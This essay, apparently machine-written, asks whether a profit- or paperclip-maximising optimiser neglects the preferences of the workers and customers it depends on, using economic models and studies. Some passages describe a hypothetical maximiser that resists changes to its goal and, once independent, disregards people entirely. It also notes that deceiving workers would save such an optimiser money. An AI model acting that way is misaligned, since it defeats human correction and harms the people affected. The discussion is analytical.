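# Can a single-objective optimiser rationally neglect the preferences of the people whose labour and purchases it depends on?

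## The question, and what counts as neglect

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an example of how a superintelligence, meaning any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could go wrong. Well-meaning programmers give the machine the wrong goal, and it starts turning first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It does this without hostility to people, who are not part of the quantity it maximises, and it would resist any attempt to change that quantity. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom called the general claim behind the story the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can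 go with more or less any final goal. On this view, greater intelligence alone would not make a machine care about people.

A single-objective optimiser ranks every option by one fixed quantity, such as paperclips or profit, and gives nothing else any weight of its own. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is powerful enough to take whatever it needs. A weaker one would have to buy its steel wire and pay for it by selling something that somebody wanted, probably with the help of hired staff. Can an optimiser in that position rationally neglect the preferences of the people whose labour and purchases it depends on?

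### Companies and single-minded machines

The closest real equivalent to a paperclip maximiser is a profit-seeking company, and writers on both sides of the argument about AI have made the comparison. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a BuzzFeed essay that Silicon Valley's capitalists had imagined superintelligent AI as "a devil in their own image", as Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) reported. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted the likeness but rejected the inference that fear of AI must be a delusion. He argued that evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, politics for electability and capitalism for money, and that none of these processes inherently accounts for the other things people value. His example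 was Facebook, whose employees know perfectly well that offline friendships matter, although the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

*Corporations as Paperclip/Profit Maximizers*, a forum essay on the same analogy, gives an older case. Steam engines cut the cost of pumping and hauling, so companies burned coal, and the smoke darkened nineteenth-century London and damaged its inhabitants' lungs. The companies did not pay for this damage. The essay assumes that they "were not malicious, but they were indifferent".

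A real company only approximates a single-objective optimiser. Bostrom denied that companies are superintelligences, arguing that they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that the people inside a company have interests of their own. An executive may pass up a gain for the firm out of fear of personal prosecution, and even a tobacco company's staff would balk at a plan to turn them into paperclips. Even the best-known defence of the profit motive, the economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), does not make profit the only objective. It held that a manager's duty is to carry out the owners' wishes, and that owners usually want the largest profit they can get "while conforming to the basic rules of the society", which for Friedman included both law and ethical custom. Companies are still the best-studied approximation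 available, since economists have long worked out what a firm would do if profit were all that counted.

### The usual reply, and the baker

If companies are much like paperclip maximisers, one might expect them to have done far more harm than they have. Katja Grace made this point in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by applying a standard argument for AI catastrophe to companies. Companies pursue goals that differ from human goals, and large companies can do far more than any individual, so by the same reasoning they ought to be wrecking the future. Most people do not believe that they are. Grace observed that companies' goals overlap enough with human ones that many people are broadly in favour of having companies around. Grace also mentioned other possible reasons why companies have not done more harm, including that they consist of people who can rein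 them in and that they may lack the intelligence or coherence to do worse.

The usual reply to the paperclip story appeals to trade. A company must please its customers and keep its workers, or it will have no revenue and nobody to do the work. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* confidently applies this argument to machines. It says that corporations act "without love or care for human beings", yet have supplied much of what people want because they compete for business. It predicts that the first machines of superhuman intelligence will be expensive and use enormous amounts of electricity, so they will have to cover their costs by catering to people. The essay adds the qualification "at least for a while", but doesn't explain what would end that period.

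Adam Smith set out this reasoning in 1776, in the chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* headed *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*. Smith argued that a person in civilised society always needs the help of a great many people, but a whole life is barely long enough to befriend a few, so most of that help cannot come from affection. People can get it by offering others something they want in return. Smith therefore wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of "their regard to their own interest", not because of their benevolence.

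People who quote the line tend to leave out its context. Smith thought it vain to expect help from benevolence *only*, which leaves room for a baker who is also kind. The argument would hold even if the baker were a single-objective optimiser, but Smith's baker is not one. Smith also discusses the beggar, the one person who chooses to depend chiefly on the benevolence of others. The beggar has nothing to offer in exchange, so the baker's self-interest doesn't help him until someone gives him money out of charity.

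*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, gives the modern version of the argument from trade. Tastier or cheaper bread raises the baker's profit, so a baker who cares only about profit has reason to learn what customers like, sometimes before they know it themselves. The essay also describes a bakery whose noise disturbs nearby residents. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on someone who is not a party to the deal. The argument from trade does not cover these residents, because as neighbours they have no purchase to cancel and no labour to withdraw.

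### Indifference without neglect

Dependence is central to the reply, and here it means needing something that another person can withhold. A bakery depends on its assistants for labour and on its customers for money. It also needs flour, but it doesn't depend on the flour in this sense, because flour can't choose to withhold anything.

How credibly a person can refuse a deal depends on what they would be left with. Their *outside option* is the best they can get by refusing. For a bakery assistant it may be a job at the supermarket down the road, or a period without work; for a customer it may be another shop's loaf, or no loaf. A person who has a choice will deal only if they get at least their outside option. Economists call this condition the *participation constraint*. Friedman had the same idea when he wrote that in an ideal free market all the parties to an arrangement "benefit or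 they need not participate". The comparison includes everything about the deal that matters to the person, not just wages and prices. An assistant might turn down better pay at the supermarket because the bakery's hours fit around a child's school day.

Indifference to another person's preferences means giving those preferences no weight in one's goal, while neglect means letting them have no influence on what one does. An example that Immanuel Kant used in 1785, to ask whether self-interested honesty has moral worth, also shows this difference. A shopkeeper gives every customer the correct change, but only to attract more business. A customer's wish for the right change has no weight in his goal, yet it determines what he does, so he is indifferent to her preference but does not neglect it.

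Friedman described the same thing on the employer's side. A company that is the main employer in a small town may find it worthwhile to pay for local amenities, because they help attract good staff and may lower the wage bill or reduce petty theft and sabotage. The town gets the amenities whatever the company's motive, but companies like to present such spending as social responsibility. Friedman regarded that label as hypocritical window dressing, though he thought self-interest justified the spending itself.

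We can test for neglect by asking whether the conduct would have changed if the person's preferences had been different. Kant's shopkeeper would have no commercial reason to count carefully if customers did not mind losing a few coins, so their preference has some effect on his conduct. The test also shows that neglect can be partial. In Alexander's example, Facebook has every reason to respond to what keeps its users looking at the screen and no reason to respond to their liking for spending time with people elsewhere. It therefore attends closely to one of their preferences and neglects another.

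On this definition, a swindler who carefully studies a victim's wishes does not neglect them. Showing that an optimiser responds to people's preferences therefore does not show that it treats them well, or even that it leaves them better off than if they had never dealt with it.

### What "rationally" means

"Rational" has a narrow sense here. Bostrom argued that an agent with a definite top goal judges its options at any moment by how well they would serve the goals it holds then. Neglecting people's preferences is therefore rational when it yields more of whatever the agent maximises than responding to them would, and irrational when it yields less, regardless of what is fair or what a sensible person would do. Bostrom also concluded that such an agent will generally have no reason to give itself a different goal, since the change would make its present goal harder to reach. A paperclip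 maximiser, for example, could not ordinarily expect more paperclips from becoming a philanthropist, so it would consider people's preferences only as a means to more paperclips.

The quantity an agent maximises depends partly on the period over which the agent counts it. Profit this quarter and profit over twenty years are different objectives, since cutting staff training could raise profit this quarter but reduce it over twenty years. Friedman's company town makes sense only if profit is counted over the longer period.

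How a firm treats its workers does not by itself show what a competent optimiser would do. Arbital notes that companies often make worse strategic decisions than their smartest employee would have made. A firm that drives away good workers may have calculated that it can do without them, or it may have blundered. A firm that treats them well may do so because a manager has a conscience.

With these terms in place, the optimiser's problem fits on one line:

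*Maximise X, subject to each person getting at least their outside option.*

More formally, the optimiser picks the plan *a* that maximises *X*(*a*), subject to the condition that *U*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *O*ᵢ for every person *i* whose labour or money the plan requires. Here *U*ᵢ(*a*) is how good the plan is for that person by their own standards, and *O*ᵢ is how good their outside option is. The optimiser is indifferent to preferences in the sense that *X* doesn't include them. Only the preferences of those people affect its choice, through the condition. The condition sets a minimum, so the optimiser has no reason to give anyone more than *O*ᵢ unless doing so would raise *X*.

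### The parts of the question

How closely an indifferent employer or seller will follow what people want depends on what it loses by ignoring them, not on the floor alone. For example, it may have to pay a higher wage for an unpleasant job or lose sales on a product that few people like. These losses come from dependence itself, even without competition from rivals.

Rivals matter because they supply many of the outside options. Where there are many employers and shops, a person who refuses one deal can take another that is nearly as good. In the limiting case, which economists call perfect competition, no single firm can influence the price. Where there is only one employer or seller, *O*ᵢ may be very low. The optimiser may also be able to lower it further, for instance by buying up the alternatives, and so satisfy the condition without treating anybody better. Friedman's ideal market rules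 out coercion by assumption, but an optimiser that cares only for *X* would respect such a rule only where breaking it would set back *X* on balance.

*U*ᵢ also poses a difficulty, because people accept or refuse according to what they believe they will get. A worker may not learn that the dust in a workshop is harmful until years after taking the job. Bad treatment that nobody can see, or that nobody can punish, may make the participation constraint look satisfied when it is not.

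So far *X* has been fixed. Over a longer period, the economy may favour some objectives over others as firms and investors gain or lose wealth. Friedman warned that if an executive spends customers' and employees' money on social causes, they can leave for firms with fewer such scruples. Their power to leave, which restrains an indifferent firm, could therefore also reduce the number of generous ones. Which firms survive is a separate question from what any one firm should do today. How actual AI agents behave when told to make money is a third question, and needs experiments to answer.

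The last part concerns the list of people the optimiser depends on. Arbital points out that companies must deal with rivals of equal size, governments, public opinion and many necessary trade partners. A sufficiently advanced paperclip maximiser might become independent of all of them, and an agent that can take another apart for its atoms does not need to bargain with it. Smith similarly observed that most animals, once grown, need no help from any other living creature and make no bargains. If the optimiser reached that position, the list would be empty and the condition would no longer apply, leaving only the instruction to maximise *X*.

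## Why an indifferent employer or seller still responds to preferences

Suppose a bakery's owner cares only about profit and needs an assistant for an hour. The owner can offer her money, and can also spend money on making the hour more bearable, for instance on an extractor fan for the flour dust or a floor that isn't slippery. Call the wage *w* and the spending on comfort and safety *a*. The assistant values the job at

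*w* + 4√*a*

and her outside option is worth 30. The square root means that the first improvements matter most to her. Raising *a* from 0 to 1 is worth 4 to her, but it takes another 3 of spending to give her a further 4.

The owner wants the cheapest offer she will accept, which means minimising the wage *w* plus the spending on comfort *a*, subject to *w* + 4√*a* ≥ 30. An offer worth more than 30 to her would be wasteful, so the wage is 30 − 4√*a*. The total cost is then 30 − 4√*a* + *a*, which equals 26 + (√*a* − 2)². This is lowest when *a* is 4, so the owner spends 4 on comfort and pays a wage of 22, for a total of 26 an hour. An owner who spent nothing on comfort would have to pay 30 for the same hour, so neglecting her wish for comfort costs the owner 4 an hour.

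Spending more on comfort would not save money either. With 9 spent on comfort, the wage could fall to 18, but the hour would cost 27. The employer's cost is lowest where one more unit spent on comfort is worth exactly one unit of pay to her, because beyond that point pay is the cheaper way to satisfy her. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025) sets out the general version of this problem, with any number of job features. The employer looks for the cheapest mix of pay and job features that will satisfy the worker, so the mix depends on the worker's tastes. In this model, if Mas's employer buys him a less comfortable chair that is $200 cheaper, it is because he would not give up $200 of pay for the better one.

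Under the test for neglect, the owner does not neglect the assistant's preferences, because the owner would act differently if they were different. If she cared more about comfort and valued the job at *w* + 6√*a*, the owner would spend 9 on comfort and pay her 12. If she did not care about comfort at all, the owner would spend nothing on it and pay her 30.

Yet she ends up with a job worth exactly 30 to her in all three cases. Even the neglectful owner, who pays 30 in cash, leaves her no worse off than the attentive one. The saving of 4 goes entirely to the owner. What changes her position is her outside option:

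| Outside option | Comfort | Wage | Cost to employer | Cost if the employer ignores comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| 20 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

As the worker's alternatives get worse, only her wage falls at first, and comfort stays at 4. The wage reaches zero when her outside option is 8, and below that comfort falls. Even when her outside option is 4, the owner still spends something on comfort, because the first unit costs 1 and is worth 4 to the worker. An employer can therefore be very attentive to what a worker likes while giving her almost nothing. It uses her preferences to cut its costs, and her total gain rises and falls with her outside option.

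Comfort stays at 4 for so long because the example assumes that extra money is worth the same to the worker however much she has. Mas points out that people who can command better jobs usually take part of the improvement as better conditions. In the United States in 2014, benefits such as health insurance were more than twice as large a share of total pay at the 80th wage percentile as at the 20th. If the example reflected this pattern, poor alternatives would reduce the worker's comfort as well as her pay, well before her wage reached zero.

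The same reasoning applies to customers. Suppose a customer values a loaf at 10 + 4√*q*, where *q* is what the bakery spends on better ingredients, and another shop's loaf would leave her 5 better off than having no bread. The bakery can then charge her at most 5 + 4√*q*. It does best by spending 4 on ingredients and charging 13, which leaves 9 towards its other costs and profit. If it spent nothing on ingredients, it could charge only 5. If the other shop's loaf got worse and left her only 2 better off, the bakery would still spend 4 on ingredients but charge 16.

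### Do employers pay for bad conditions?

If workers must get their outside option, a job with worse conditions should pay more than an otherwise similar job. Economists call the difference a *compensating wage differential*. Adam Smith described the idea in 1776, observing that public hangmen earned more because their task was obnoxious. The economist Sherwin Rosen developed its modern form in 1974 and 1986. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) describes Rosen's view of a job as a tied sale, in which workers sell their labour and simultaneously buy the job's features.

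In Rosen's simplest case, some jobs are clean and others are dusty. Each worker has a minimum wage premium she would accept to work in dust, and each firm has a cost per worker of removing it. Firms that can remove the dust for less than the premium do so, and the others pay the premium. The premium settles where the number of workers willing to take dusty jobs equals the number of such jobs. If it settles at 3 an hour, a profit-seeking firm will install a filter that costs 2 an hour per worker, but not one that costs 5. The workers who mind dust least end up at the firms where removing it costs the most.

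The premium therefore reflects the preferences of the worker who is only just willing to take the job. Somebody with asthma might need an extra 20 an hour, but the firm can fill its posts without her, so it has no reason to take account of her. A firm that offers everyone the same benefits can also neglect some workers' preferences. Mas thinks employers probably design health insurance to attract high earners and then extend it to the rest. He cites Ouimet and Tate (2023), who found that more generous health benefits attracted high-income workers and made low-income workers more likely to leave.

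Economists have had great trouble confirming that bad conditions raise pay. Williams describes an early comparison of wages across American occupations by Lucas (1977). Repetitive work went with higher pay, but jobs that needed physical strength generally paid less than sedentary ones. Brown reviewed the research in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market* (1980) and found only inconsistent support for the theory. A common explanation was that the studies had left out ability. More able workers can earn more anywhere, and they use some of that advantage to get more pleasant work, so good pay and good conditions occur together even if each worker faces a trade-off between them.

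Later researchers followed the same people from job to job, which removes fixed differences in ability. According to Lavetti's *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (2023), this helped with one bias but exposed others, because people don't change jobs at random and can't move freely. A worker who leaves a dangerous, badly paid job for a safe, well-paid one has simply found a better employer. Lavetti and Schmutte studied workplace safety in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility* (2018), using data on every job in Brazil from 2003 to 2010. They found that the usual methods of following workers over time made the underestimate worse, and argued that researchers must also allow for differences between workplaces.

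Even a perfect experiment could mislead. Mas imagines a plant that becomes safer, after which its managers save money by introducing a shift pattern that workers dislike. The job is worth the same to workers as before and the wage has not changed, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that workers do not value safety. This does happen to some extent. Lee and Taylor (2019), cited by Mas, found that when safety inspections made workplaces safer, as much as 40 per cent of the offsetting cut in compensation came from fringe benefits instead of wages.

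There is better evidence that conditions matter to workers and that employers adjust them. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay most but disagree on which they would rather work for, and that non-pay aspects of jobs account for half of the variation in what the same worker earns at different firms. A wage tax can test whether employers adjust conditions, because it raises the cost of satisfying workers with cash relative to untaxed comfort. In the bakery example, a 20 per cent wage tax would raise spending on comfort from 4 to 6.25. Arold and colleagues (2024) found a corresponding pattern in Canadian union contracts, where higher taxes went with more clauses on workers' rights and lower pre-tax wages. However, unions negotiated those contracts, so they do not show what an employer would offer unprompted.

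Whether dangerous work earns fair compensation is still disputed. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post about a New York Times article, sides with the economist Peter Dorman, a long-standing critic of the idea, though the blogger acknowledges that they may both be wrong. The dispute bears more on the claim that workers are fully compensated than on the claim that employers respond to preferences. An employer that chooses the cheapest combination of wages and comfort may still offer little of either.

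### Workers who stay can still work badly

We have assumed so far that every hour of work is equally productive. In practice, the assistant can turn up and burn the bread. She can withhold part of her labour without resigning, but the participation constraint covers only her decision to take the job.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, start from the fact that monitoring everyone's effort costs employers money. If a worker could immediately find another job just as good, the threat of dismissal would not deter her from slacking. The employer can make the threat effective by paying more than she could get elsewhere. In a simplified example, if slacking for a month is worth 100 to a worker and her chance of being caught and sacked is one in ten, then keeping the job must be worth at least 1,000 more to her than losing it to deter her. Economists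 call pay an *efficiency wage* when it exceeds the going rate because it brings in better work.

If every employer raises pay for this reason, none pays more than the others. But firms hire fewer people at the higher wage, and the resulting unemployment means that workers again lose income if they are dismissed. This kind of good treatment works through fear and requires some people to be out of work. It also depends on how hard workers are to monitor. If a camera raised the chance of getting caught to one in two, the job would have to be worth only 200 more than losing it, and an indifferent employer would cut pay accordingly.

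Akerlof (1982), in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, gives a different reason for paying above the market rate. He argues that a group of workers shares a norm for a fair day's work, and that generous pay can raise that norm. Workers return the higher wage with more effort than the job strictly requires, much as people exchange gifts. If so, an employer has to respond to a wider set of preferences, including workers' sense of fair dealing, which matters even when nobody is thinking about dismissal.

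A dispute at the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone shows what can happen when that sense breaks down. In January 1994 the company demanded that its American workers accept 12-hour shifts rotating between day and night, and a 30 per cent pay cut for new hires. The union's contract expired in April and its members went on strike in July. The company brought in replacement workers and kept them on when the strikers offered to return in May 1995. The two sides did not settle until December 1996. Four years later the company recalled 14.4 million tyres after a series of accidents in which the tread came away from the tyre.

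Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, asked whether the dispute had made the tyres worse. They compared tyres of one size made at the Decatur, Illinois, plant in 1994–96 with those made there before and after, and with tyres from a non-union plant in North Carolina and a plant in Quebec with much calmer labour relations. After allowing for the number of tyres made, their age and their model, they found that claims for damage or injury were 339 per cent higher for the Decatur tyres made during the dispute than they would otherwise have been.

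Drivers' habits and hot weather do not explain the difference, because the Decatur tyres from the dispute also did worse in Firestone's laboratory tests, which ran sample tyres at rising speed until they burst. The replacements' lack of skill does not fully explain it either, because complaints were relatively low for tyres made in early 1995, when the plant had many replacement workers. Complaints were high for tyres made in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions, and highest around the end of 1995, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side. Long shifts alone are not a good explanation, since the plant kept them after the settlement, though without the rotation.

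The evidence fits resentful or distracted workers, but it would also fit quarrels between the two groups or careless inspection. Krueger and Mas call it circumstantial and warn against generalising from one firm in a unique period. They estimate that the extra defects killed more than 40 people. Within four months of the recall, the company's stock market value had fallen from $16.7 billion to $7.5 billion. The recall also covered tyres from other plants, however, so the fall does not measure the cost of the dispute. For a firm that pursues only profit, the deaths would matter only through lawsuits and lost sales, which came years after the savings on wages.

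*The Payoffs of Higher Pay* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026) studies a more ordinary case, a large American company that chose to pay at least $15 an hour in all its warehouses. Half the warehouses already paid that much, and workers in the rest got rises of between 50 cents and $2. Head office set the same minimum everywhere, so the size of each rise did not depend on what local managers thought of their workers. Emanuel and Harrington could therefore compare warehouses with larger and smaller rises, before and after the change.

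A raise of a dollar an hour, or 5.5 per cent, roughly halved the rate at which warehouse workers left. Unexcused absence fell by 18.6 per cent, about half of it because the same people turned up more reliably and the rest because of a change in who worked there. Workers moved 5.7 per cent more boxes per hour, up from 6.80 to 7.19. Average pay in the affected warehouses had been $18.02 an hour, so each box cost about $2.65 in wages both before and after the raise. The company also saved on replacing people who left.

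The productivity result is less certain. When Emanuel and Harrington reassigned the pay rises among warehouses at random, they got an effect at least as large about 12 per cent of the time. The change also took place during the pandemic. But some years earlier, output rose by 16 per cent at another of the company's warehouses when pay increased from $16 to $18. Studies of minimum wages have had more varied results. Emanuel and Harrington cite Ku (2022), who found that tomato pickers in Florida worked faster after an increase, and Hill (2018), who found that strawberry pickers in California worked more slowly.

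An optimiser will stop raising pay when a further 1 per cent brings less than a 1 per cent rise in output and the savings on turnover don't make up the difference, however much workers would welcome more. The warehouse study also suggests that a firm can stop short of that point without noticing that a further rise would pay for itself. The company had previously aimed for the middle of the local range of wages, and may have passed up such a rise for years.

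### What the argument takes for granted

Neglecting preferences can be cheaper when workers or buyers cannot see what they are getting. The bakery's assistant gets her 30 only if she knows what she is accepting, and Rosen's theory likewise assumes that workers and firms have perfect information. If the owner could make the assistant believe that he was spending 4 on comfort while he spent nothing, he could hire her for 22 instead of 26, and the job would be worth 22 to her instead of 30.

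She must also be able to leave. Lang and Majumdar (2003), in *The Pricing of Job Characteristics When Markets Do Not Clear*, showed that when another job is hard to find, bad jobs need not pay more than good ones, even if workers care about the difference. If hers is the only bakery for miles, her outside option may be close to the bottom of the table.

Finally, the conclusion holds only if the owner cannot force her to work. The calculation takes her outside option as fixed, but an owner who can threaten her can make it worse. If refusing would leave her worse off than working with no wage and no comfort, he would not have to offer her either. He would still have to get careful work out of her, and that would depend on how closely he could watch her.

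## What competition adds

Suppose the bakery assistant's work brings in 36 an hour after every cost except her own. An owner with no rivals can satisfy her for 26, as before, and keep the other 10. Then a second bakery opens, and its owner is just as indifferent to her. To hire her, he has to offer a job worth slightly more than 30 to her. One worth 31 costs him 27 an hour and leaves him 9. The first owner must then beat 31 or lose her. The two keep outbidding each other until an hour of her work costs the full 36. Her employer then spends the same 4 on her comfort and pays her 32, which makes the job worth 40 to her. Each owner raised his offer because a smaller profit was better than none, not because he wanted her to have the extra 10.

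Without a rival, an owner who spent nothing on comfort made 4 an hour less than an attentive one, but he still made money. With a rival, he can't hire the worker at all. He can pay her at most 36 an hour in cash without losing money, and the rival offers her a job worth 40.

Customers gain in the same way. Suppose a loaf costs 6 to make, before any spending on better ingredients. The bakery that spent 4 more on ingredients and charged 13 made 3 a loaf and left the customer 5 better off. Rivals can undercut it until the price falls to its cost of 10, which leaves the customer 8 better off. A baker who used the cheapest ingredients would have to charge 2, well below the 6 the loaf costs to make, to leave her equally well off.

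All this requires a rival owner who has a use for the assistant. She must know about the rival's offer and be able to accept it, and the owners must not agree to stop bidding. The result also depends on whether workers or jobs are scarce. If two assistants wanted the only job in town, they would underbid each other, and the gain would go back to the owner.

### The paperclip market

Perfect competition takes this bidding to its limit. Imagine a market for boxes of paperclips in which

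*price = 100 − quantity sold*

The keenest buyer would pay almost 100 for a box, and the sixtieth would pay 40. Every box costs 40 to make, however many a firm makes. That 40 includes an ordinary return on the owners' money, so a firm selling at 40 does as well as it would in any other trade.

If the firms sell 40 boxes in total, the price is 60 and they make 20 on each box. That profit attracts new paperclip firms. At 50 boxes the price is 50 and firms still make 10 on each, so more enter. At 60 boxes the price is 40 and nobody has a reason to join. If sales went above 60, the price would fall below cost and some firms would leave. Free entry therefore brings the price to 40 and sales to 60. Most buyers would have paid more than 40, so together they gain 1,800, which is half of 60 × 60, while the firms earn only their ordinary return.

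Suppose the owners want different things. One wants profit, another wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, and a third wants to support a donkey sanctuary. Each pays 40 to make a box and sells it for 40. The third owner can't charge 41 to fund the sanctuary, because buyers would go elsewhere, and can't pay staff less, because they would leave too. The second would like to make extra boxes and keep them, but each would cost 40 that the firm doesn't have. An owner with savings could pursue such goals until the savings ran out. Otherwise, whatever the owners want, they can do little except serve buyers at cost.

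According to *Perfect Competition*, an online essay, producers in a perfectly competitive market lose all their surplus and with it their slack and freedom of action. The essay also notes that the model never holds exactly, because it requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full knowledge of the market and no transport costs. Identical products are also a drawback for any buyer who wants something other than the standard article at the lowest price. The two bakeries were closer to real competition in that respect, because they competed over comfort and ingredients.

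The essay then describes a hypothetical world of perfect competition in which wages fall to bare subsistence. The bakery assistant's outcome looks like the opposite because two bakeries were bidding for one worker, whereas the essay assumes there can never be a shortage of labour. Competition between employers raises a worker's outside option only while workers are scarce enough to be worth bidding for.

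### How a narrow goal can serve many people

Sixty boxes is also, in one sense, the right number to make. The sixtieth is worth 40 to its buyer, and its wire and labour would have fetched 40 in some other use. A sixty-first would be worth 39 to its buyer but still take 40 worth of wire and labour from other uses. If the firms stopped at 40 boxes, somebody willing to pay 59 would go without a box that costs 40 to make. A firm doesn't have to know any of this, because it only has to compare the price with its costs.

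*The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay comparing markets with misaligned AI, gives an example of what happens without such prices. An American professor touring the Soviet Union in 1989 noticed that citizens' cars had no windscreen wipers. Thieves took the blades, and replacements were hard to find. Soviet factories could make the blades, but the planners had neither the information nor the incentive to make enough spares. An American car-parts shop stocks them because it profits from selling them, although its managers are no kinder or more far-sighted than the planners were.

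The general result is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately proved in its modern form in 1951. It assumes that nobody can influence prices, everyone is fully informed, there is a market for everything people care about, no deal affects outsiders, and people always want a little more of something. Under these conditions, any outcome in which supply matches demand is *efficient*, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off.

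To prove this, suppose some other arrangement would suit at least one person better and nobody worse. Anyone who would be better off can't have been able to afford her share of it at market prices, or she would already have bought it. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they have now, or they could have bought it and spent the difference on something they wanted. The alternative therefore costs more than everyone's combined income. That income is the value of what people started with plus the firms' profits, and the firms have already chosen the most profitable plans at those prices. So the alternative would need goods that nobody can produce.

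The argument requires only that firms maximise profit. They need not be kind, but a firm with a different goal could undermine the result. For example, the paperclip enthusiast, with enough money, would make the sixty-first box and continue producing more.

Efficiency is a weak standard, however. An economy in which one person owns everything can be efficient, because helping anyone else would make the owner worse off. The assumptions that guarantee efficiency are also demanding. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, competitive outcomes are generally not efficient, and a government that knew no more than the traders could still improve on them.

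### Should profit be a company's only aim?

If profit-seeking firms serve people this well, perhaps a company's managers should aim only at profit. Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd debated this in the Harvard Law Review in the early 1930s, as Zingales recalls in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*. In 1962 Milton Friedman wrote, in a sentence that Elrick and Thies quote, that the one social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, but only through "open and free competition without deception or fraud".

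Friedman's 1970 argument is mainly about who owns the money. He held that an executive who spends company funds on a social cause is in effect taxing its owners, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without having been elected to do so. In 2002, the economist Michael Jensen put more weight on the welfare of society. He argued that a manager cannot maximise several things at once, so one who must serve workers, customers and neighbours, with no rule for trading off their interests, has no real objective and can excuse almost any decision. Jensen thought society does best when every firm maximises its long-run value, except where there are monopolies or externalities, which he left to governments.

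Jensen argued against stakeholder theory, the view that managers should run a company in the interests of everyone its decisions affect. A different objection is that even if managers work for the owners, there are limits to what owners are entitled to request. If it would be wrong for a shareholder to poison a river to save money, it would also be wrong for her to hire someone to do it. Owners can excuse a manager from giving their money to charity, but not from duties they have no right to waive. Friedman's deference to law and ethical custom answers this objection only where law or custom already forbids the harm.

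The philosopher Joseph Heath takes the economic argument for profit-seeking more seriously than most of its critics do, and uses it to limit how managers may make money. He argues that society tolerates profit-seeking because competition makes it benefit other people, so it is justified only where markets work. A manager may undercut a rival, and even ruin her, because buyers gain from the contest, but he may not make money by dumping waste on the neighbours, misleading customers or keeping competitors out, even if doing so is legal. Critics reply that no real market meets the theorem's conditions, so managers will often be unable to tell which profits are off limits.

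Heath addresses his rule to people who can feel bound by it, but a single-objective optimiser would treat a market failure as another source of profit.

### Whose preferences competition leaves out

Competition gives firms a reason to satisfy people's preferences in proportion to the money behind them. If a box of paperclips sells for 40, a buyer with only 30 to spend can't have one, however badly she needs it, while somebody who would pay 45 on a whim can. This outcome can still be efficient in the theorem's sense, because giving her a box would leave somebody else 40 worse off. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a government could reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth first and then letting the market work. In practice it would struggle to do so without weakening people's incentives, and a profit-seeking firm has no reason to try.

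Willingness to pay can also be a poor guide to what is good for the buyer. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* uses the painkiller OxyContin as its example. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, played down the risk of addiction, but it also needed doctors to prescribe the drug and pharmacies to keep filling the prescriptions. The company, doctors and pharmacies did not have to conspire, because each could profit from something patients would pay for. A reader commented that the market had, if anything, followed people's desires too well, and that the desires were at fault. On either account, many customers died even though the sellers had not neglected what those customers wanted.

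People outside a transaction are in an even weaker position. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply the idea of an externality to AI systems. In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and keeps running it. The system has what they call direct alignment, because it does exactly what its operator wants. It lacks social alignment, which takes account of everybody affected. Users who dislike the network can leave it, but leaving is not an option for people who never used it and are still affected by the polarisation.

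Suppose that making each box in the paperclip market produces smoke that does 30 of damage to people living nearby. They aren't buying or selling in this market, so the price stays at 40 and sales at 60. The total damage is 1,800, which equals the buyers' gain, so the industry produces no net benefit.

Suppose also that a filter costing 10 a box would stop the smoke. A firm whose owner cared about the neighbours might want to fit one, but its costs would rise to 50 while its rivals went on selling at 40, and it would lose its customers. So competition, which protected the assistant and the customer, makes things harder for the neighbours by removing the surplus that a kinder firm could have used to pay for the filter. It also increases the smoke, because a single seller would hold back output to keep the price up and so pollute less. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that,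 in general, when one condition for efficiency fails, restoring another can make matters worse.

Taxes and subsidies are the classic remedy, and Korinek and Balwit think they suit AI systems as well. If the government charged 30 for every box made without a filter, every firm would fit one, even those that didn't care about the neighbours. The price would rise to 50 and sales would fall to 50. Buyers would gain 1,250 instead of 1,800, but nobody would breathe smoke. Korinek and Balwit also discuss bans, minimum standards, rights to sue and informal social norms. They don't want to get rid of every externality. For instance, a firm that wins customers hurts its rivals, but society generally accepts this as long as the firm obeys the law and consumers benefit. Somebody other than the firm or its customers has to impose each of the formal remedies.

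### English hospitals and fixed prices

When firms compete on price, it can be hard to tell whether competition makes them treat people better, because a cheaper firm may simply be a worse one. English hospitals offer a clearer test. Patients of the National Health Service (NHS) pay nothing for hospital care, and in the mid-2000s the government began paying hospitals a fixed price for each type of treatment. A hospital could then attract patients only by being better or more convenient than its rivals. From 2006, family doctors had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of at least four hospitals.

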